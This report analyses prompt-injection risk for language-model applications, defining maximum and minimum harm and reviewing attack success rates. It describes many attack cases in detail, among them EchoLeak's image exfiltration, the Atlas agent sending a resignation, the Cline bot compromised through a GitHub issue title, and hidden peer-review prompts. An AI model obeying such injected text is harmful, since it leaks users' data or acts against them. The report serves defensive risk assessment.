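# Weighing Risks and Benefits of Limited Language-Model Applications That Remain Open to Prompt Injection

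## What prompt injection is and why it has no complete fix

Prompt injection is an attack in which text given to a language model makes it depart from the instructions of its developer or user. A language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, as a sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), predicts the next token, and repeats this until it has written an answer. Developers build applications on these models by writing instructions, attaching the material the application has to work on, and sending both to the model as one prompt. If the attached material contains something that reads like an instruction, the model may follow it.

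In *Prompt injection*, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) described an attack on a translation app that told the model to translate the user's text into French. The user instead entered an instruction to talk like an eighteenth-century pirate, and the model produced "Yer system be havin' a hole in the security". This was harmless because only the person who had asked for the pirate talk saw it. Willison got the same result on GPT-4, a later model with a separate slot for the developer's instructions, by making the user's text imitate an entry in that slot.

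### An email assistant

An assistant might read Alice's inbox, search her old mail and send messages in her name. Each of these abilities is a tool, a function outside the model that the model's output can trigger. The model writes a line in an agreed format, and ordinary software reads it and runs the search or sends the message. A privilege is permission to read particular data or take particular actions, and this assistant has many. An agent is a model that chooses and uses tools over several steps to carry out a task.

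Alice asks for a summary of her unread mail. The software fetches the messages and pastes their text into the prompt beneath her request. One message, from a stranger, tells the assistant to forward her three most interesting recent emails to an outside address. (Willison proposed almost the same email for a real prototype, with an added instruction to delete the evidence.) If the model follows the stranger's instruction, it outputs a tool call to search her mail, then another to send a message. The software runs both because a tool call prompted by the stranger looks exactly like one prompted by Alice, so the stranger can carry out the attack with her email address and no password.

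Attackers already send mail of this kind. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported that the security company Barracuda had analysed emails carrying a malicious attachment for the human reader and hidden instructions for the assistant summarising the inbox. In another of Barracuda's examples, an invoice email told the summarising model to add a fake priority action changing a supplier's payment details. That attack works even if the model has no sending tool, because the summary misleads an employee into sending the money.

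The pirate case is direct prompt injection, because the attacker types into the application. Alice's case is indirect, because a third party plants the text in content that the model reads during its work. Jailbreaking, which overlaps with prompt injection, is a user's attempt to get a model past the rules its maker trained into it, for instance to obtain instructions for making a drug. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) counts a jailbreak as prompt injection only when the user's text imitates a source with more authority, such as the developer. For someone weighing risk, the important difference is whose privileges the attacker gets to use, since a jailbreaker usually has only their own, while the stranger who writes to Alice gets hers.

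### The NCSC's argument

David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, set out the case for thinking the problem permanent in December 2025. David C is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, which withholds most staff surnames according to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*. The argument comes down to this:

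1. A language model processes instructions and data as one stream of tokens.
2. Nothing in the model enforces a boundary between them.
3. Defences inside the model, such as training it to prefer the developer's instructions or marking outside text as data, only change how likely it is to follow an injected instruction.
4. So these defences cannot guarantee that it never will.

Current models read all their input as a single stream. The claim that this stream has no internal boundary needs more support, because chat models do label their input with markers that show where the user's text starts and where a tool's output ends. Ye and colleagues tested what those labels do inside the model. They trained simple classifiers to read, from a model's internal activity, which label a passage carried, and they used identical text under every label so that the classifiers could learn nothing from style.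 Then they ran the classifiers on a conversation about gardening. The classifiers gave passages in the style of the model's private reasoning an average probability of being reasoning of 85% with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the entire conversation was labelled as the user's words. The classification therefore depended on style, and the labels had almost no effect. That case study used one small open model, but the team found the same pattern in others. The pattern would explain why a model can treat an email that sounds like Alice as if it came from her.

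Better labels don't obviously help. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, quoted in Willison (2025), point out that attackers can include the delimiters in their own text or claim that their instructions take priority. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters and role labels as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that training models to rank instructions by source reduces the risk without eliminating it, and notes that researchers evaluated this training mainly on models outside deployed agents.

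David C's title refers to an older attack that looks similar. Websites keep their data in databases, which take commands in a language called SQL. A careless site inserts visitors' text directly into its commands, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can make the database run it. The Record lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims of the 2010s. Parameterised queries stop this. The developer sends the command with a blank in it and the visitor's text separately, as the value for the blank. The command is already fixed, so the database can store the text or compare it with something but never run it.

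A language model has no such blank. Alice's request and the stranger's email both influence which token the model picks next. They have to, because the model can't summarize an email that has no influence on its output.

David C therefore prefers to class prompt injection as a confused deputy problem. A confused deputy is a privileged component that someone without its privileges can trick into using them on their behalf. The usual fix is to make the deputy check who authorized each request. A language model cannot reliably make this check, so David C calls it "inherently confusable". CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, describes the same pattern in a purchasing agent in joint guidance released in May with the Australian Signals Directorate, the NCSC and three other agencies. An attacker who compromises one minor tool gains the agent's power to alter contracts and approve payments,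 and the logs look legitimate because every action came from a trusted identity.

### What the formal results prove

David C of the NCSC writes that prompt injection "may never" be totally mitigated and that there is "a good chance" of this. This is an engineer's judgement, not a theorem, and other practitioners share it. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security project OWASP, still called the problem unsolved and gave the same reasons. Since 2025, several groups have tried to prove something stronger. Their theorems are useful, but each covers less than its paper's title suggests.

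Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, come closest to the NCSC's argument. They require that a model's control decisions, such as whether to call a tool, depend only on the meaning of untrusted text and never on how someone encoded it. They then ask how well anyone could tell, from the model's internal representation of a piece of text, whether it came from a trusted source. If both sources are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

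$$P_e^{*} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when trusted and untrusted text produce the same distribution of representations to 1 when the two never overlap. The word "send" starts out with the same representation whoever wrote it, so at that level TV is below 1 and some error remains. (For the deeper states that drive decisions, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap.) The last step concerns training. Any message has endlessly many encodings and training covers finitely many, so good behaviour on the training examples cannot certify good behaviour on the rest.

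That supports the NCSC's conclusion that no guarantee follows. It does not show that every model can be successfully attacked, because a model may still correctly handle an input that training fails to certify. In the paper's tests, two small models refused all five injections tried. The required property is also not quite the right one, since a model that forwarded Alice's mail to every stranger who asked, in any encoding, would satisfy it. The theorem exempts models whose design separates trusted from untrusted text. Researchers have built early versions of these, so the boundary missing from present models might exist in later ones.

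Two other results concern filters placed in front of a model. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) considers a wrapper that rewrites each prompt before the model reads it, and gives a computer-checked proof that no such wrapper can do all three of these things at once: treat similar prompts similarly, leave every safe prompt unchanged, and make every rewritten prompt safe. In the proof, each prompt has a danger score and counts as safe if its score is below some threshold. Safe prompts shade continuously into prompts exactly on the threshold, so a wrapper that leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes no sudden jumps must also leave some threshold prompts unchanged, and those do not count as safe. Bhatt and colleagues say their theorem does not cover filters that reject suspicious messages, which do make sudden jumps, or retrained models, checks on output and human review.

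*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) does cover filters that reject prompts. Under cryptographic assumptions, it constructs models with harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from innocent ones, because the harmful request is inside a puzzle that the filter doesn't have time to solve. The paper acknowledges that these models are contrived. It also deals with harmful content in general, so it applies only indirectly to Alice's inbox.

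*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) contains the result that matters most for an email assistant. One of its examples is an email that asks for a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. The email contains no hidden command, and whether the agent should act depends on whether the approval is real. If the agent cannot check, a genuine email and a forged one look identical, so it must act on both with the same probability *p*. It falls for the forgery with probability *p* and wrongly refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − *p*. The probabilities of these two errors add up to 1, and training cannot change the sum.

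Asking the department head would change it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say they have not shown that such indistinguishable pairs always exist, since that depends on what a particular agent can verify. But the arithmetic applies to a human clerk as much as to a language model, so a future model that perfectly separated instructions from data would still face the same limit.

### A vulnerable model in a safe system

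Developers can make some systems built around a model safe from some harms, even if nobody can make the model itself immune to prompt injection. Pant and colleagues explicitly exclude systems in which software outside the model decides which tool calls go through.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) illustrates the gap with a proof. Alice asks an agent to summarise an email. The agent looks up her account number, reads the email and shows her the summary. It also has a tool for fetching web pages, which this task never uses. The attacker's email contains an instruction to fetch a page on the attacker's site with the account number in the address. If the model follows it, the attacker gets the number. A monitor, a piece of conventional software that every tool call must pass through, can prevent this by withdrawing the web tool as soon as the agent reads the email.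 The model can be just as susceptible to the injection as before and still attempt the call, but the monitor refuses it.

Dongol's computer-checked theorem generalises this. If, when the agent first reads untrusted content, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call, the attacker learns nothing that the same agent would not have revealed with a model that ignores injections. The theorem assumes that a trusted planner fixes the steps of the task before the agent reads anything untrusted, that each injection can trigger only a single call, on a schedule fixed in advance, and that the attacker cannot time the agent's messages.

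This kind of safety makes an assistant less useful. One that loses its sending tool when it opens the inbox cannot reply to what it has just read, and Dongol notes that a monitor that refused every call would trivially pass the test. The proof also covers only leaks. Dongol's monitor would not stop the fake priority action in Barracuda's invoice, because the action calls no tool, and Alice would find the attacker's bank details in her summary.

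## The most and the least harm a successful injection can do

Whether a monitor like Dongol's is worth the inconvenience depends on the maximum and minimum harm of an injection. The maximum harm is the worst an injection could do to the tool as built. The minimum harm is the worst it could still do after the developer removed every privilege the task doesn't need. No source defines these terms as a pair, although the ideas are familiar to practitioners.

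### Defining the two amounts

David C of the NCSC writes that if a system calls tools based on a model's output, the most harm an injection can do is the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to those tools. Willison had asked a looser version of the same question in 2023, in the full title of the post with the pirate: "What's the worst that can happen?"

The closest published statement of the least harm a successful injection can do is a caveat in Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which advises developers on which abilities to avoid combining in one agent. Meta says that the rule prevents the highest-impact consequences of prompt injection but not "lower consequence outcomes", such as misinformation in the agent's response. Misinformation is the harm that remains when an attacker can control only the words of the response. Whether its consequences really are lower is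 discussed later in this section.

The definitions can be made exact. Let *y* be everything the model outputs during a session, including its tool calls, and let *P* be the set of privileges the tool holds. Let *h*(*y*, *P*) be the harm that results once the surrounding software and the people who read the output have acted on it. An attacker with full control of the model picks the worst possible *y*, so the harm to plan for is

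$$H(P) = \max_{y}\; h(y, P)$$

The maximum harm is *H* for the privileges the tool has now. The minimum harm is *H* for the smallest set of privileges that still lets the tool do its task, or the lowest *H* if more than one such set exists. An attacker can leave a privilege unused, so removing one never increases *H*, and the minimum never exceeds the maximum. The difference between them is the harm that the developer can remove without giving up any of the task.

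Both amounts are worst cases. The minimum harm is not the mildest effect an injection could have, which for nearly every tool is something trivial, such as a change in writing style. Neither amount measures how likely an attack is to succeed. A short list of the worst outcomes is often enough for *h* in place of a number, since lost money and leaked letters have no common unit.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives a reason to keep assuming that an attacker gains full control, even though steering a model through a long crime is harder than making it say something odd. OpenAI trained a language model to attack the company's browser agent, and the model learned to steer the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or even hundreds of steps.

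The definitions also need a rule for when to stop tracing consequences, since almost any mishap could eventually lead to bankruptcy. A workable rule is to stop at the first check that the attacker can't influence, such as a bank clerk who telephones a supplier before changing its account number.

### Taking an inventory

To find the maximum harm, write down six things about the tool:

1. What it reads, and who could have written any part of that.
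2. What private data it can reach.
3. What it can change.
4. Every way its output leaves, including messages, links and images that load by themselves.
5. What it remembers from one session to the next.
6. Who relies on its output.

The next step is to assume that an attacker chooses every tool call and every word of the output, and to look for the worst use of the whole list.

The first entry should describe what the model receives, which can differ from what the user sees. *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* (Arntz, 2026) lists ways of hiding text that Barracuda found in emails, including comments in the message's underlying code, invisible styling and zero-width characters. The developer has to check whether any of this reaches the model, because that depends on how the particular tool extracts the email.

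Links and images belong in the fourth entry because a web address can carry data out, as in Dongol's example with the account number. A link sends the data only if the user clicks it, but the program displaying the answer may request an image's address automatically.

Suppose that Alice's assistant, besides reading, searching and sending mail, can delete messages and keeps notes on her preferences. Its inventory might look like this:

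| Entry | Alice's assistant | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | New mail from anyone | Start the attack by emailing her |
| Private data | Her whole archive | Find contracts, payslips, medical letters |
| Can change | Deletes mail, sends mail as her | Impersonate her and remove the evidence |
| Ways out | Outgoing mail, links, images in summaries | Send out what the search found |
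| Remembers | Notes on her preferences | Leave an instruction that outlasts the email |
| Who relies on it | Alice, and everyone who trusts her address | Deceive her, or her colleagues and friends |

The entries do more harm together than separately. An attacker could request a password reset on the website of Alice's payroll provider, which would then email her a reset link. Following instructions in the attacker's earlier message, the assistant finds the link, forwards it and deletes both emails. The maximum harm therefore extends to every account whose password can be reset through her inbox, unless a further check, such as a code sent to her phone, stops the attacker. The attacker could also disclose her archive and defraud anyone who trusts mail from her. Meta's example of a hypothetical Email-Bot with much the same abilities includes phishing messages to the user's friends.

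Tools from different makers can combine in ways that neither maker would notice. In 2023, ChatGPT users could install plugins that gave it new tools, and Willison had written one that answered questions from a user's own database. A user might install it alongside an email plugin. A stranger could then send an email with instructions for ChatGPT to look up customers in the database and hide their details in a link for the user to click. Willison tested the database part of this, and ChatGPT produced the link. An inventory of either plugin alone would have missed this risk, so the inventory has to cover everything available in the session. Willison calls the dangerous combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta".

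### What injections have reached

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office programs, can access the emails and files that the employee using it can open. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security worked out how an outsider could steal that material by sending the employee one email. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe how the attack of that name works. The employee later asks Copilot an ordinary question about work. Copilot retrieves the outsider's email along with internal documents, follows the instructions in the email, and writes an answer containing an image whose address includes confidential details. The program showing the answer tries to load the image, which sends the details to the outsider. The employee doesn't click on anything and sees at most a broken picture.

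Copilot could not send email on its own, so a list of its sending tools would have been empty. Microsoft had considered other ways data could leak, but the researchers got past its filter for injected emails, its software that removed outside links from answers, and its list of approved sites from which images could load.

The flaw is not known to have harmed anyone. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, a month before Aim Security published the details, and found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of an injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system, but the only known use was by the researchers who reported it. Ratings of the potential harm also differed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft scored the flaw at 9.3 out of 10 on a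 standard severity scale and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5, although both described a leak that needed no action by the user.

The same analysis describes ShadowLeak, a test on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent with access to a Gmail account and the web. A crafted email made the agent look for sensitive messages and visit a web address containing the messages' contents. The request came from the agent's servers, so monitoring software on the user's computer might not have recorded it. The researchers reported that the attack succeeded in all of their repeated controlled tests.

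An attacker with a mail account can do more than take data. OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, has an agent mode that clicks and types on web pages as the user would. In one demonstration, a malicious email in the user's inbox contained instructions for the agent to send the chief executive a resignation letter. When the user asked for a draft of an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the resignation instead.

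Nobody lost a job over the resignation email, because the attack came from OpenAI's automated attacker and OpenAI used it to train the agent further. But a list of risks that covered only secrets and payments would have missed this attack, since the agent disclosed nothing and used a privilege that many assistants need, sending mail as the user. The harm would also depend on facts outside the software. A mistaken resignation is easy to explain to a friendly employer, but much harder if the employer wanted the user to leave. OpenAI says that a successful attack could hypothetically affect anything the user can do in a browser, including sending money and deleting files.

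In February 2026 someone exploited an injection flaw in a bot run by Cline, a company that makes a coding assistant. Cline had set up the bot two months earlier to sort problem reports on GitHub, where it keeps its code. The bot used Anthropic's model Claude and could run commands on its host machine, and anyone with a GitHub account could file a report. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan reported on 1 January that an attacker could take over the bot through a report's title and then reach the company's publishing credentials. Cline did nothing until Khan went public on 9 February. It then removed the bot within half an hour, but when it replaced its credentials, it deleted the wrong one and left the exposed one working. On 17 February an unknown person used that credential to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program.

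For about eight hours, the altered version installed a second program, OpenClaw, on the computer of anyone who installed or updated Cline. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads and describes OpenClaw as an AI agent with full access to the machine. Cline said that OpenClaw is legitimate software, that nobody took user data, and that the impact was low. These accounts can both be true. The most harm the attacker could have done was to put hostile code, such as a program that steals passwords, on thousands of programmers' machines. The attacker instead installed a program the users hadn't asked for, and Willison (2026) was thankful that it had gone no further.

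Cline's own assessment of the bot comes very close to David C's test. The company concluded that giving a model command access while it reads untrusted text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning the ability to run commands on the machine.

### What remains without the tools

Alice's assistant could instead be limited to what its task requires. If the task is to summarise today's mail, it doesn't need access to the archive or its own notes, or the ability to send or delete mail. The window that shows the summary can also stop loading images and display web addresses as plain text. The assistant can then only read today's messages and show Alice text, so an attacker who controls it can choose what that text says.

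Barracuda's invoice, with its fake instruction to change a supplier's payment details, required nothing more. The minimum harm depends on who uses the assistant, even if the code is identical. If Alice pays her company's suppliers, it is roughly the largest payment she can approve on her own. If she is a student with no one to pay, it may be a missed deadline.

The minimum harm also depends on how the developer describes the task. If the task includes answering mail as well as summarising it, the application must be able to send mail, and the minimum harm includes whatever a stranger could do by sending mail from Alice's address. The developer can therefore reduce the minimum harm by narrowing the task.

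Alice might not spot a fraudulent request in a summary as readily as she would in an email. Arntz quotes a developer, Apollo Raines, who says people have learned to distrust email but "haven't learned to distrust their AI assistant". An employee who would have deleted the invoice may act on the same request when it appears in a list of the day's priorities, because it looks like the assistant's recommendation. Reading the email more closely won't help if the instruction in it is invisible.

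A test at Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers, shows how persuasive an injected message can be. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, explain that the tester sent a customer €0.02 with an injection in the transfer's description. When the customer asked the assistant in the bank's app for recent transactions, it displayed a fraudulent request to confirm the customer's identity again. The request appeared inside the real app and could refer to real transactions. Bunq's filters had let the description through because it looked like ordinary transaction data on its own.

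Bunq has since fixed the flaw. Vissers and Van hamme's company, Blue41, sells security for AI agents, so it has an interest in emphasizing the danger, and this was a controlled demonstration with no real victim. The attack is still believable because it needed only the customer's question, the list of transactions and an answer that the customer would trust. A customer who obeyed the message could give an attacker the means to enter the account, which the assistant itself might never have had.

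An injected assistant can also ask the user for private data that it can't reach. Willison describes an experiment in which Kai Greshake's team hid text in a web page and opened the page beside Bing Chat, then Microsoft's chatbot. The chatbot began trying to learn the user's name so that it could include the name in a link that would send it to the attacker. The second entry in the inventory should therefore include whatever the user would tell the tool if it asked.

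These cases make Meta's phrase "lower consequence outcomes" hard to accept as a general description. Meta also says that an injection would have "no meaningful impact" on an Email-Bot with no access to sensitive data or systems. That is right for the bot Meta has in mind, which runs in a test environment where nobody acts on its output. But Meta also describes a research assistant that browses the web without access to the user's private data, and a person may buy, invest or travel based on its findings. Misinformation does less harm than a stolen archive in many cases, perhaps most, but not necessarily in all.

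### Rankings, reviews and a one-dollar car

The earliest well-known example of hidden text aimed at AI search was a joke. In 2023 the computer scientist Mark Riedl added a line to his academic web page, in white text on a white background, asking Bing to mention that he was a time travel expert. Willison reported that Bing then described him as one. In the same post, Willison imagined shops using hidden text to win AI-written product comparisons. If one did, customers would get a worse product and competitors would lose sales. Neither harm requires the model to have access to tools, and the competitors may never have used the search engine.

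Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. An agent without a wallet can't make the payment, but it could still tell its user that one was due. The attacker would then have to persuade the user to pay.

Some researchers have hidden instructions in their papers to influence peer review, in which other researchers judge a paper for a journal or conference, because some reviewers now give the paper to a chatbot. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 papers from 14 universities in eight countries contained such instructions in white text or extremely small type, according to The Japan Times. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) sorts the instructions it found by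 type. Ten papers contained instructions to give a positive review, and in two of them the instructions also said to leave out negatives. Three contained instructions to recommend acceptance for the paper's "exceptional novelty" and other merits. One longer instruction listed the strengths the review should emphasize. Schneier (2025), in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*, called the practice an obvious extension of hidden text in CVs and traced the idea back to Riedl.

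It is less clear that the instructions worked. *Publish to Perish* (2025) reports a simple test of one, in which the model listed negatives despite being told not to. Its review was positive, but it also gave the paper a very high rating without the hidden text, so the test doesn't show that the instruction made the review positive. That was a small test of a crude instruction, and the rest of the study is a search for more effective ones. If one succeeded, the person harmed would most likely be another author whose better paper lost its place, rather than the reviewer or the conference. The sixth entry in the inventory should therefore include the people affected by a decision as well as those who read the output.

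The operator of a tool can be the victim too. In December 2023 Chris Bakke, a technology executive, told the sales chatbot on the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, to agree with everything the customer said and to add that each answer was a legally binding offer. He then offered one dollar for a Chevrolet Tahoe, a large SUV, and the chatbot agreed and called it a legally binding offer. Bakke didn't get the car, but the dealer got a lot of publicity, and other visitors came to see what else the chatbot would say.

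This was direct injection, and the chatbot had no tool for selling anything, so the harm was embarrassment and some wasted time. If it had been able to issue sales contracts, the harm to the dealer would have been greater. Removing a chatbot's privileges doesn't settle whether its promises can legally bind its operator. A customer who dictated the promise himself would have a weak case, but one who received a false price because of someone else's injection might have a stronger one.

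Operators sometimes also worry about the embarrassment of users extracting the developer's instructions from the model. Mascellino mentions an example from Barracuda in which a fake maintenance request was meant to make a support bot reveal its configuration. Willison advises developers to treat the instructions as public from the start and not bother hiding them. A developer who does this, and keeps passwords and private data out of the prompt, reduces this part of the minimum harm to almost nothing.

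### A summary that a doctor acts on

A hospital might use a language model with no tools to condense each patient's file into one page that only the doctor sees. The file includes letters from other clinics and messages from the patient, so several outsiders can add text to it. One of them could plant an injection that makes the model leave a penicillin allergy out of the summary.

This application has the same privileges as one that summarizes a gardening newsletter, yet the least harm a successful injection can do is cause a death. The attack may be very unlikely, since few people would have both the motive and the access. That is a reason to give the harm little weight when estimating risk, but it doesn't make the harm smaller.

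The definition of *h* includes harm from whatever readers do with the output, even what they do carelessly when short of time. The injury therefore counts even if the doctor caused it by prescribing without checking, though a court might care about that. If doctors at this hospital always confirm allergies with the patient before prescribing, they prevent the injury and the minimum harm is lower. A rule requiring that check shouldn't count if busy doctors skip it.

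An omission is also harder to catch than a false statement. A doctor can check each sentence of the summary against the file, but to notice that something is missing, the doctor has to read the file, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. No change to the tool's permissions can remove this risk, because the summary is useful only if the doctor doesn't have to read the whole file.

### Output that goes to another program

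Suppose that Alice's pared-down summariser passes its text to a second agent, which books her travel and sends invitations. The summariser still has no tools of its own, but its summary becomes part of the second agent's prompt, so an attacker who controls the summary can try to inject the second agent as well. *P* should therefore include the privileges of everything that acts on the summariser's output, up to the first reliable check. If the booking agent's software accepts only a date and a time from the summariser, the attacker can falsify those values, and the inventory can stop at that check.

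Such connections can be hard to see. Willison notes that Cline's bot had no access to the credentials for publishing new releases, which should have limited the damage. But the bot's job shared a cache, a store of files saved for reuse, with the nightly job that built the releases, which did have those credentials. Someone who had taken over the bot could leave altered files in the cache for the nightly job to pick up. The bot's permissions on the code itself only let it read the code and edit problem reports. Anyone who assessed the risk from those permissions alone would have concluded that an attacker could at most vandalise some reports, when an attacker could also have gained control over what Cline's users installed.

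The delay can be much longer than a night. In another of Barracuda's examples, as Mascellino reports, an attacker alters web documentation so that a coding assistant could insert a line into a program's login code that sends out users' credentials. The assistant only writes text, but if a programmer accepts the suggestion, the line runs when the company runs the program, with whatever access the program has.

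### One attack on every user

The harm discussed so far affects one user at a time. If the same text reaches *n* users of the same tool and each loses *L*, they lose *nL* in total, at around the same time. For example, a hidden line on a popular product page could lead a million shoppers to overpay by €5 each. Together they would lose €5 million, though no individual shopper would have much reason to complain or even notice.

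One method can affect many separate readers, as the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) showed when it set out to catch reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) explains that the organisers put hidden instructions into the submitted papers, which would subtly influence any review a model wrote and so leave a trace. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that this identified hundreds of reviewers. The conference threw out their reviews and rejected just under 500 papers, about 2% of all submissions, over violations of the policy.

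The organisers asked the model only to leave a trace, so their result doesn't show whether a demand for higher scores would have worked as well. The count also includes only the reviewers they caught, not those who used a model that ignored the text. But hundreds of people working separately submitted reviews that somebody else had influenced, through a model that needed no privilege beyond reading a paper and writing about it.

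The cost of delivery often limits *n*. At Bunq, each customer required a separate transfer, so reaching all 20 million at two cents each would have cost €400,000, and the bank might well have noticed. A web page costs its owner almost nothing for each additional reader. The minimum harm also depends on who is assessing it. A shopper deciding whether to use the comparison tool can put the minimum harm of that product page at €5, while the company deciding whether to release the tool has to count the harm to all million shoppers.

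## How often injection succeeds and what tests can show

The maximum and minimum harm both apply only once an injection has worked. Developers measure how often injections work with an attack success rate, the share of injection attempts, or of tested scenarios, in which the attacker reaches the goal. The rate depends heavily on test conditions. For one model in one browser test, Anthropic measured a rate of 31.5% with its product's extra safeguards off and 0.08% with them on.

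### What the percentage counts

A scenario is a staged task with an injection somewhere in the material. Alice's assistant might have to summarise an inbox in which one email tells it to forward a contract. Testers usually attack each scenario many times. With *m* scenarios, *k* attempts at each and *s* successes in total, the two common rates are

$$\text{attempt rate} = \frac{s}{mk}, \qquad \text{scenario rate} = \frac{\text{scenarios with at least one success}}{m}$$

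The share of attempts that succeed can differ widely from the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, includes a test in which the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. (A system card is the document in which a developer describes its tests of a new model.) An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. It succeeded in 0.54% of the 2,800 attempts, or about 15, all in the same scenario. The attacker therefore succeeded at least once in 1 of the 14 scenarios, or about 7%, and its success rate within that scenario was about 7.5%. Someone whose application resembled that scenario would greatly underestimate the risk by relying on the 0.54% figure.

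Test results also depend on whether the attacker can adapt. In a fixed test, the testers run the same prepared attacks against every model. An adaptive attacker revises the attack after seeing how the defence responds. Adaptive attackers have defeated published defences that looked strong against fixed attacks, and Anthropic calls reliance on fixed tests "a common pitfall". Anthropic also argues that its own adaptive tests are harsher than reality, because the attacker practises on the scenarios used for scoring and gets many tries. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up, and repeated failures may reveal the attack.

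Finally, test results depend on what counts as a successful injection. The tests in these system cards mostly count harmful actions, such as leaking private data, deleting files or sending money. An injection that made a hospital's summariser leave out an allergy would involve no such action. Even a perfect score on these tests is therefore very weak evidence about the harm that remains in a limited application with no tools.

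### No successes in 129 browser scenarios

Opus 5's best-known result comes from a browser test. The Decoder reported that attacks on the browser agent succeeded in none of 129 scenarios, under a headline suggesting that the model may have solved prompt injection for browsers. The system card confirms that none succeeded. Professional red-teamers, who are hired to attack systems to find their weaknesses, supplied the attacks. Anthropic chose only scenarios in which the model was certain to see the injection, made ten attempts at each, and used a program to check whether the attack had worked.

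The zero holds only in "auto mode", which adds two safeguards around the model. One inspects incoming material and flags anything that looks like an injected instruction. The other is a classifier that blocks dangerous-looking tool calls. The results below are for models with "thinking" on, meaning they reason in writing before they act.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Scenarios breached, no safeguards | Attempts that succeeded, auto mode | Scenarios breached, auto mode |
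|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

Opus 5 was much harder to attack than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but auto mode contributed more than the model did to its score of zero successful attacks. Attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in more than half the scenarios without auto mode and in none with it. With auto mode on, one of about 1,290 attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded, which is too few to rank it below the others.

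Auto mode may not come with Opus 5 for someone building their own application, so 3.70% is the safer starting point for them. The table also doesn't cover every user of Claude Cowork, the Anthropic product in which the test ran. Cowork always inspects incoming material, even for users without auto mode, and Anthropic left that intermediate setting out of the browser test.

A count of zero also leaves room for a rate above zero. Suppose the true chance of a breach is *p* per scenario and the scenarios are independent. The chance of seeing no breach in 129 is (1 − *p*)¹²⁹, which falls to 5% when

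$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/129} \approx 2.3\%$$

So at 95% confidence the result is compatible with any true rate up to about 2.3%. Ten attempts at one scenario are not ten independent trials, as the computer test with its single weak scenario shows, so the 1,290 attempts can't be used to lower this limit to 0.23%. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 independent scenarios with no successes.

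Even then, the calculation applies only to attacks of the kind tested. In its September card for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic explains that the attacks in its browser test were developed against Opus 4.7 and then reused on newer models. If the July attacks had the same origin, none of them were designed to get past Opus 5 and auto mode together.

### Gray Swan's test

Gray Swan, a security company, runs public competitions in which people try prompt injections against leading models. It has worked with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several developers to turn the entries into a benchmark. The version in the July card had 28 scenarios involving coding, computer use and other tool use. Gray Swan removed duplicate attacks and kept 1,130 that worked well across different models.

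A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The figures for Opus 4.8 were 0.5% and 5.5%. With 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another developer, and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Some caution is warranted because the comparison comes from Anthropic's own document, but the test conditions don't obviously favour Anthropic. The Claude models ran without additional safeguards, while the others ran as their developers offer them to the public, possibly with safeguards.

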